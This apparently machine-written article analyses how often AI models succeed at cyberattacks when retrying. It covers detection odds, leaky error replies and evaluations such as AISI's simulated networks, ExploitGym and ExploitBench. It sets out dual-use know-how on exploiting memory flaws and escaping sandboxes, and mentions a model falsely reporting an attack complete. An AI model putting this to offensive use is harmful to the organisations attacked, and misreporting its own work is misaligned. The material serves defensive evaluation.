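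The same critic also complained that the attack relied on a peculiarity of that server to avoid guessing a further 24 random bits. Shacham and colleagues had indeed found a method that didn't need the second location. If they had needed to guess both locations together, the search would have covered 40 bits instead of 16, or about 17 million times as many possibilities, which is more than any attacker could make up for by being patient. A language-model attacker, too, may gain the most from longer reasoning by finding a smaller guessing problem, after which even a simple program can do the guessing.

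### When a failed attempt can end the attack

So far, we have assumed that a failed attempt only takes up the attacker's time. Now suppose that each failure also has a chance d of ending the attack, perhaps because the company notices and permanently blocks the attacker.

Let s be the attacker's chance of eventual success. The next attempt succeeds with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without ending the attack, and the attacker is back in the starting position with the same chance s as before. So s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s, and solving this for s gives

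s = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, the attacker eventually succeeds 9% of the time. Without detection, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. When p and d are small, s is close to p/(p + d), so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. Here d is ten times p, so s is about 1/11. The attack lasts 91 attempts on average, so being able to make a million adds little to the chance of success.

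The company doesn't need a very good alarm for this. An alarm that catches only one failure in 100 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 9%. The alarm would have to catch about one failure in ten to bring that chance below 1%.

The 9% chance is for a single company. An attacker shut out of one can try another, and has a 61% chance of getting into at least one of ten companies with the same odds. This assumes that the companies don't warn each other and that being caught has no other consequences, such as arrest.

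The formula also assumes that d stays the same however the attacker behaves, which isn't true of many alarms. Shacham and colleagues considered an alarm that reacts to ten crashes within a minute. An attacker who keeps to nine a minute never triggers it and can make 32,768 guesses in about two and a half days, so this type of alarm only delays a patient attacker.

### What the reply reveals

All the calculations above assume that the attacker learns only that an attempt failed. If the reply contains more information than that, the attacker can build on earlier attempts and may need far fewer of them.

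Two hypothetical locks each have a six-digit code. The first checks the code as a whole and reports only whether it is right, so finding the code takes up to a million attempts, and half a million on average. The second checks one digit at a time and reports the position of the first wrong digit. The attacker can find the first digit in at most ten attempts and then go on to the next, so the whole code takes at most 60 attempts, and about 33 on average. Both codes are equally random, but the second takes far fewer attempts because the attacker learns when each digit is right and can keep it.

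Information theory measures the information in each reply in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits. A lock that checks the whole code at once will almost certainly reject the first guess, so its reply provides only about 0.00002 bits on average. A reply that tells the attacker whether a single digit is correct provides about 0.47 bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that the same principle applies to attacks on language models, where the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals.

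Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, describes a flaw in Tenex, an old operating system. Tenex compared passwords one character at a time, and the way it reported memory errors let a user find out whether the first few characters were right. Guessing a password of n characters therefore took 64n attempts on average, instead of 128^n/2. For eight characters, that is 512 attempts instead of about 36 million billion.

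Tenex also made the user wait three seconds after each wrong password, to prevent fast guessing. With 512 attempts, the waits add up to about 26 minutes. If the system had revealed nothing about partial matches, an average search with the same wait would have taken more than three billion years.

Nearly thirty years later, home Wi-Fi routers had a similar flaw. Their setup feature used an eight-digit PIN, with 100 million possible values. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were right, and the last digit could be calculated from the others. This left 10,000 possibilities for the first half and 1,000 for the second, or 11,000 attempts at most. Many routers had no limit on attempts. One manufacturer's routers locked for five minutes after five failures, and the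 manufacturer's own test found that trying every PIN would take about 189 hours. If those routers had checked the PIN as a whole, trying every PIN would have taken about 19 years with the same lock.

Unlike a simple guessing program, a language model can also learn from feedback outside the check itself, such as an error message that nobody planned for. If the message names the setting that blocked the request, the next attempt may be much more likely to succeed. The formula for independent attempts then underestimates the overall chance of success, because p rises as the attacker learns. The permission check on the salary file gives no such feedback, because there is no partly correct request to improve on.

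### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a company hires testers who run a language model against its login page 300 times, and every attempt fails. Those failures fall far short of proving that the page is safe.

If p were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. More generally, if all n attempts fail and n is above 30, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. To show that p is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million failures in a row.

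A limit of 1% isn't very comforting, because if p is just below it, another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The 3/n rule quantifies Anderson's warning about tiger teams.

The chance that at least one of the next 300 attempts succeeds also depends on what one believed before the test about p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives a formula for mathematics problems that combines this starting belief with a record of successes and failures. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand and all m attempts so far have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is n/(m + n + 1). After 300 failures, the model therefore has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 300 attempts.

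Now suppose the testers had begun with an even chance that the page was perfectly sound, and otherwise thought every value of p equally likely. The same 300 failures would make them more than 99% sure that the page is sound, and the chance of a success in the next 300 attempts would be below 0.2%. The whole difference comes from the starting belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes this difficulty and recommends stating what one already knows, instead of choosing a starting belief because it seems neutral or cautious. For a login page, that knowledge would include whether anyone has reviewed the code and whether similar pages have failed before.

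Even the 1% limit depends on the attempts being independent. If the model tried the same three ideas a hundred times each, the testers have learned almost nothing about whether a fourth would work. The limit also applies only to the attacker they tested, with the tools and instructions it had. A newer model has its own p, so the earlier failures don't count towards its limit.

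## Do models succeed more often when given more time and computation?

A model's chance of success in a single run depends partly on how much time it has to work. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured this on practice break-ins and on tasks from other fields. More computation helped a great deal on the break-ins but very little on some of the other tasks.

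### Longer runs on practice break-ins

Most of the data come from the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, who gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens on seven sets of tasks. They recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first got a task right, which let them calculate what the results would have been with a limit of 1 million or 10 million tokens. Two of the sets concern security. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and the other is a simulated company network with a limit of 100 million.

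The success rates of all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. A test capped below 10 million tokens would have made those tasks appear too hard for the models.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, so the next gain of that size would take a billion tokens. Every run at the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. At the same price per token, a run twenty times as long would still cost less than $1,200.

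The gain from each doubling of tokens may shrink as the total grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks as their token use rose from 100,000 to 100 million. All four systems kept finding better solutions, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

### What a 14-hour time horizon means

AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The calculation has three steps:

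1. Estimate how long a human expert would need for each task.
2. Run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
3. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert two hours, if those tasks resemble the ones in the test. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

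Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI reports an increase from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one slightly weaker model.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than it looks. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so a 14-hour horizon extends the curve beyond the data. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also wrote in May that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate a horizon. The increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence, because both figures are well within the range of task lengths.

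The budget has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks. Roughly, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A low limit therefore cuts off the long tasks first, and the test's own limit partly determined the two-hour horizon.

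### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one run of 50 million or twenty runs of 2.5 million each. If a task needs at least 10 million tokens, every short run has p = 0, so the formula for repeated attempts gives zero chance of success for any number of short runs. Short runs make more sense when the task fits comfortably within one and success depends on which idea the model happens to try first.

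McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions that models answered without tools, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On three sets of programming and mathematics tasks that involved tools, the gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points and appeared only near the top of the tested budgets. Three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one on the mathematics tasks, though that set had only 12 tasks.

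The comparison left out the security tasks. But the tool-based results, which favour depth first and restarts second, are probably the better guide to network attacks, because these also involve tools and a long chain of dependent steps.

Counting ten runs as a success if any one of them succeeds also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that parallel runs were often limited because the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their own answers was correct. A model attacking a login page doesn't have this problem, because a successful attempt opens the account.

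The same study found that long single runs stopped improving, which seems to contradict AISI's results. One possible reason is that the study excluded methods that compress the model's earlier text, whereas AISI's runs continued by summarizing earlier text.

### What a model can learn from "refused"

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. In a capture-the-flag task, the model can run a command, read the error and try something else. Models had no such check on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. The scores of all six models tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Letting a model submit a few revised answers raised the best score, but nearly all of that gain came within three submissions.

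Models that can check their work don't always benefit much from a larger budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, models could run code any number of times, but nearly doubling the budget from 16 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 points.

A control that returns only "refused" gives the model very little to check its attempts against. When the permission check on the salary file refuses a request, the model can't tell whether any request it could make would work.

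Telling a model only whether its answer is correct can still help on some tasks. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, resubmitting answers raised success by 25 percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and by only 9 when they didn't. This is plausibly because the models had several candidate answers, so learning that one was wrong eliminated it and gave them a reason to try the next. The same feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the mathematics tasks or on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

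A login page resembles the exam if the model has a short list of likely passwords, because it can try each one. The permission check is different because the attacker has one account and wants one file, so after a refusal it has nothing else to try.

### A simulated company network

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

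No model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. It also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, which no model had completed before.

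Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and three with a rate between 7% and 65%. But an attacker who can retry doesn't need a high rate. At 30% per run, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so five runs would cost about $425.

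That calculation assumes that a failed run has no consequences for the attacker, which was true on this network. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms, so d, the chance in the earlier formula that a failure ends the attack, was zero. The results therefore show what a model can do in a network that nobody is watching. Some small companies have networks like this.

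### Results on better-defended networks

AISI's later network, Zero Energy, had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The controls included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on the machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.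 AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work.

This is strong evidence that a capable model with enough time can compromise a hardened network, but the test was easier than its designers intended. An error in the router's settings gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach, so the control as deployed didn't match the control as specified. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

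Zero Energy also had no human or AI security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks. In one arrangement, the defender kept the attacker from capturing any flags, at a fraction of the cost of another arrangement. The work predates the release of OpenAI's first Astra model by months, so it doesn't establish how a defender would fare against the attackers that beat Zero Energy.

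### How 400 runs ended

Success rates alone don't show why runs fail. To examine this, Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same machine, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. Each run could last up to 25 steps and counted as a full success only if the model broke into all three services.

| Outcome of 100 runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
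|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 0 | 21 | 72 |
| Ran out of steps | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |
| Service errors | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

In 101 of the 173 failures, the model stopped early. Qwen often reported that the attack was complete after breaking into one or two of the services. Gemini stopped in eight runs because the machine appeared to be switched off in its first scan.

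The 33 runs that reached the step limit are harder to interpret because some might have succeeded with a few more steps, while others might have failed anyway.

The service errors occurred because Anthropic's servers were overloaded that night, not because of the attack, and Erdem's program didn't retry the rejected calls. An early draft of the paper wrongly described these errors as safety refusals by Claude, which Erdem corrected after checking the logs. It is worth ruling out technical errors like these before treating a model's failures as evidence of good behaviour.

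Starting again would have overcome many of these failures. With a 25% success rate, Qwen would have a 94% chance of at least one full success in ten independent runs. Claude's runs were not independent, though, because the overload came in clusters. Its success rate against the web service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. An attacker facing such an overload would do better to wait a few hours than to retry immediately.

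All four models were much less capable than the best models of 2026, and Erdem tested them on a single target that was built to be broken into. The instructions listed the stages of the attack in order. These conditions are close to ideal for persistence, since every run had three open routes and the machine imposed no penalty for failed attempts.

Newer models fail in a different way on harder tasks. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, which triggered the rule against repetition. On the mathematics tasks, when models were told whether each answer was correct, 30% of runs ended this way and only 5% used up their tokens. A bigger token budget would not have helped that 30% unless something had also led the model to a new idea.

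### Which failures persistence can repair

Trying again can overcome failures caused by bad luck. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones six times and failed four times, so it had the necessary skill and its failures were due to chance. Failures caused by stopping early are even easier to fix, because the program running the model can tell it to continue or start it again. After a service error, the program only needs to retry later.

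If a model was still making progress when it hit its token limit, it needs a longer run, but if it had already made a fatal mistake, a fresh start is a better use of tokens. AISI found signs of both when it divided the total cost of its runs by the number of successes. As the token limit rose, the cost per success first fell, because more runs had time to finish, and then rose as money went into runs that were no longer making progress.

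If a model lacks the skill for a task, an attacker can switch to a better model, but running the old one again won't help. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results levelled off well short of the end, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it had reached the limit of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy look similar, given that two newer models succeeded every time. Switching models usually helps, but AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

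A model can fail a test because its token limit is too low, even if it has the skill to succeed. With a limit of 10 million tokens, every run on The Last Ones would have failed, and a tester might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to get through the network. The tester could check this by raising the limit and seeing whether the model gets further. If it does, the earlier failures are weak evidence of what an attacker willing to use more tokens could achieve.

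Persistence can't help when no route is available, but none of these experiments tested that case. Erdem's machine had three known ways in, and The Last Ones had a planned chain of 32 steps. Zero Energy comes closest, because its designers had planted no route and knew of none, but the models found one. Similarly, a company that knows of no way to its salary file may still have one.

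## What happens when protections are switched on?

The tests on simulated networks measured how far a model gets against a whole system, with whatever protections its designers chose. To measure the protections' effect, researchers have to run the same attack with and without them. One group did this in May 2026, using flaws in how programs handle memory.

### Memory flaws and mitigations

A program keeps its data in memory, along with records of what to do next. Some flaws let an outsider's input overwrite memory that it should never reach. Usually this only crashes the program, but an attacker who controls the overwrite precisely enough can make the program run the attacker's own commands, which is called code execution. If the company's file server program had such a flaw, an attacker could run commands with the program's rights and read the salary file without going through the permission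 check.

Three mitigations that make the step from crash to code execution harder matter here:

- Address randomisation hides where a program's code and data are in memory.
- A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the record of where the program should go next, and the program stops if that value has changed.
- The memory sandbox in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, replaces full memory addresses with restricted references, so that a corrupted object can't point outside its own area.

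### 898 flaws and two hours

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each flaw, the model received the program's source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggered it, but not the repair. It had two hours to write a working exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to run code on a separate target. The model could attack the target repeatedly and reset it to a clean state. The target held a secret string that the model could obtain only by running code with rights it wasn't supposed to have. A run counted as a success if the model submitted the string and an AI judge agreed that it had used the supplied flaw.

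In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched the protections off and used research access that removed the AI companies' safety filters. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120. Mythos Preview's 83% failure rate doesn't measure how safe the programs were, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and not all of them have known exploits.

Wang and colleagues then re-ran each model's solved tasks with standard protections on. Ordinary programs got address randomisation and canaries, and V8 got randomisation and its sandbox. The Linux kernel got randomisation and a rule that blocks ordinary programs from using user namespaces, a feature that would let them reach more of the kernel. The table gives the number of tasks solved before and after.

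| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
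| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

With protections on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. Four other models kept none, but they had only 38 successes between them to begin with. If each success had a 6% chance of surviving, as for GPT-5.4, all 38 would disappear about one time in nine, so the zeros don't show that these models do worse against protections than GPT-5.4. At Mythos Preview's 29% survival rate, the chance of losing all 38 would be a few in a million, so the difference from Mythos Preview is real.

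In one case, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line test input for a V8 flaw, which caused a crash only in a special version for developers. With address randomisation and the sandbox off, it went on to achieve full code execution on the normal version. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer work out the addresses it needed, and the sandbox blocked its later steps.

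### How much of the fall is luck?

Wang and colleagues made one attempt per task and re-ran only the tasks that a model had just solved. Some of those solves will have been lucky. A model that solves each task half the time would fail about half of its solved tasks in a second run, even with the protections still off. Wang and colleagues did not report such a run.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a second benchmark, gives some idea of how much luck affects the results. It ran each model three times on each of 41 V8 flaws. When Mythos Preview achieved code execution on a flaw at least once, it typically did so in two of the three runs. If its 157 successes on ExploitGym without protections were equally repeatable, a second run without protections would have reproduced about 105 of them. Luck would then account for the drop from 157 to 105, and the protections for the drop from 105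 to 45.

With this correction, the protections appear to have stopped closer to 57% of the attacks than 71%, though the correction is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks. If the weaker models' results are less repeatable, their correction would probably be larger, so the table may also exaggerate the differences between models.

The 45 successes are not a full count of what Mythos Preview could do against protected programs, because only the tasks it had solved without protections were re-run with them on. Some of its 741 failures without protections were probably bad luck, and it might have exploited a few of those flaws on a second try with protections on.

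The count of 157 may be slightly too high because of how successes were judged. For most models, two AI judges checked each success and people settled their disagreements, but Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tests with Claude as the only judge. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human reviewers on 58 runs, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

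### Six hours instead of two

Many runs hit the two-hour limit, including 24% of Mythos Preview's, so Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview gained quickly in the first hour and was still adding successes well after the second hour, with no clear levelling off.

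In the two-hour runs, all seven models together solved about 190 different flaws. Adding the six-hour runs raises the total to 239. Since Opus 4.6 had stopped improving, Mythos Preview must have solved most of the extra flaws, although some may have been solved because of the second try rather than the longer time.

These curves show how much extra time helps against unprotected programs, but not whether four more hours would have recovered any of the 112 tasks that Mythos Preview lost when the protections went on. A longer limit should recover many of those tasks if the protections mainly slow an attacker down, but none if they block the attack completely.

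### Other flaws, and a filter in front of the attacker

Mythos Preview obtained the secret string on 226 tasks, using the supplied flaw on 157 of them and a different flaw on the other 69. GPT-5.5 obtained it through a different flaw on 90 tasks. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. In a few runs it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another.

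Wang and colleagues excluded these runs from the success counts, and therefore from the re-run with protections on. That makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but an attacker who wants the salary file wouldn't care which flaw opened it. The 45 successes therefore understate the danger to a protected program that contains several flaws.

Wang and colleagues also tested a different kind of protection by restoring OpenAI's usual safety filters for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used any tools and the rest while it was still exploring.

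With OpenAI's filter on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to zero, compared with 21 when the memory protections were on. But the instructions openly asked for an exploit, so this shows only how the filter handles an undisguised request. The filter is also part of OpenAI's service, not the target's defenses, so it does nothing to stop an attacker who uses another company's model.

### ExploitBench

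Lee and Brumley tested a model on 41 flaws in the normal release version of V8 and kept the protections (address randomisation, canaries and the memory sandbox) on throughout. The model received both the fix and a description of each flaw, and had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

Lee and Brumley also recorded partial progress, using a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, controlling memory inside the sandbox, reading or writing memory outside it, and controlling what the program runs. The last step in the top tier is code execution. For each flaw, they counted a capability if the model showed it in any of three runs.

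| Furthest stage, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gained code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight publicly available models gained code execution in these runs, and their progress stopped at the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did gain code execution on one flaw when it worked through OpenAI's own coding software.

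Lee and Brumley argue that the public models failed because they couldn't reason well enough, not because they ran out of turns. The models' failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, and Mythos Preview succeeded with the same 300-turn limit. This is good evidence that raising the limit alone wouldn't have been enough, but a model that gave up early might still have succeeded if something had made it continue.

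To test this, Lee and Brumley had the software prompt a model to continue if it stopped early, to submit what it had if it went 50 turns without submitting, and to concentrate on its best lead once it had used three quarters of its turns. The prompts raised the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini's from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview gained code execution on 16 flaws with the prompts and 18 without them.

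*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic article by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), gives a higher figure of 21 flaws, which combines the runs with and without prompts. The three extra flaws may not be due to the prompts, because Mythos Preview had six chances at each flaw in the combined runs instead of three. A model with a one-in-three chance of exploiting a flaw in each run will succeed at least once in three runs 70% of the time, and in six runs 91% of the time.

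The counts also imply that 13 flaws appeared in both sets of runs, five only in the runs without prompts and three only in the runs with them. This split looks like ordinary variation between runs, since three more runs without prompts might also have added three new flaws.

With protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. These results are hard to compare, partly because in ExploitBench it had three runs per flaw and could study the repair. The ExploitBench flaws were also more promising targets, and Google offers a $10,000 bounty for the first working exploit of each. Many of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym came from an automated search for crashes, and some of those may not be exploitable at all.

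The difference in time limits may also matter. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox, it took an average of 7,487 seconds, or about two hours and five minutes. ExploitGym's time limit would have ended many such runs before they reached code execution. Part of the fall from 38 to 17 V8 successes may therefore have happened because the protections slowed the attacker past the time limit, and an attacker with more time could still succeed.

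### Results from newer models

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. It gained code execution on every flaw in at least one of five attempts, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because the flaws are old and the model may have learned about them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw and exploited a different one from memory instead. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it.

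OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports success rates of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Sol scored low because of the 300-turn limit, and its score rose to 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

This qualifies Lee and Brumley's conclusion that reasoning affected success but the number of turns did not. Looser limits doubled Sol's success rate, but Astra's was still more than three times as high, so the choice of model mattered more. Astra's 61% failure rate may not be entirely due to the protections, since OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all.

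Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the 869 tasks in a revised ExploitGym, and Sol on 30.3%. OpenAI removed the time limit for these runs and reported only one overall rate for each model, so the scores can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 17% or used to measure the effect of protections.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test on a complete browser happened by accident. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find new flaws in a widely used browser and break out of it, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours.

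In that case, switching on the missing protections delayed the attacker by at most half a day and did not stop it. The attacker already had a working exploit and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, so the finding may not hold for weaker attackers. It is also a single result on an unnamed browser, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to check it.

A second tester, the security company Irregular, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested Astra for OpenAI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tasks rated Hard, which used real software and hardware, rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any task rated Elite. There were only seven Elite tasks, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The result is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't establish that the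 hardest targets are out of reach.

### A defended company network

Memory protections cover only one step in an attack on a company. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a whole network. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), concludes that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which each model controlled its own attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without special tools. Half of each model's score depended on finding flaws in compiled software, and the other half on how far it got through a defended network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Booz Allen based the scores on network records, not on the models' own reports.

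Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. With a stolen employee login, Mythos gained administrator control of the network on every attempt. Three other models also gained full control. In a harder version without a login, only Mythos got in.

The two versions test different controls. The model starts the easier one with a valid login, so only the harder one shows a model getting in from outside.

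Booz Allen's network was monitored with traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, but recording an attack for later scoring doesn't stop it. A company would want to know whether the sensors raised an alarm early enough for somebody to cut the attacker off. Booz Allen also didn't publish a matching run without the defences, so the scores don't show how much the defences slowed the models down.

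Results of this kind can also depend on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the test with a score of 13, but it rivalled Mythos after Booz Allen added an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. A model that fails against a protected network may therefore need better software rather than better reasoning. A harness made much less difference in ExploitBench, where OpenAI's own software took GPT-5.5 one step further on a single flaw. Perhaps a harness helps more with a long attack made of fairly routine steps than with one very hard technical problem.

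In Booz Allen's report, all nine models tested scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Booz Allen also says that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it, and The Next Web points out that the report doesn't reconcile the two statements. Booz Allen launched a product against AI attackers alongside the report and claims that such defences cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Nobody has independently verified that figure.

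### Hard barriers, random secrets and skill

Canaries, like address randomisation, are probabilistic protections, which rely on a secret value being hard to guess. If guessing were the only way past them, GLM-5.1 would have the same chance per guess as Mythos Preview. The large differences between models suggest that the stronger ones learned the secret, avoided needing it, or narrowed the possibilities enough to guess it.

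ExploitBench supports this. Its grader ran every exploit with three different memory layouts and gave credit only if the exploit worked in all three, so one that depended on a single lucky guess would almost always have failed. Mythos Preview's 18 successes therefore came from exploits that worked reliably despite the randomisation.

The V8 sandbox is specified as a hard barrier, yet Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 of 41 flaws. The sandbox contains no secret that an attacker could guess by luck, so it must have had gaps as built.

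Most of those gaps were probably there before Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues describe agents that escaped the sandbox using methods that security researchers had already published, and some of the V8 flaws they gave the agents were known flaws in the sandbox itself. An escape through a supplied flaw doesn't show that the agent could have broken the sandbox another way.

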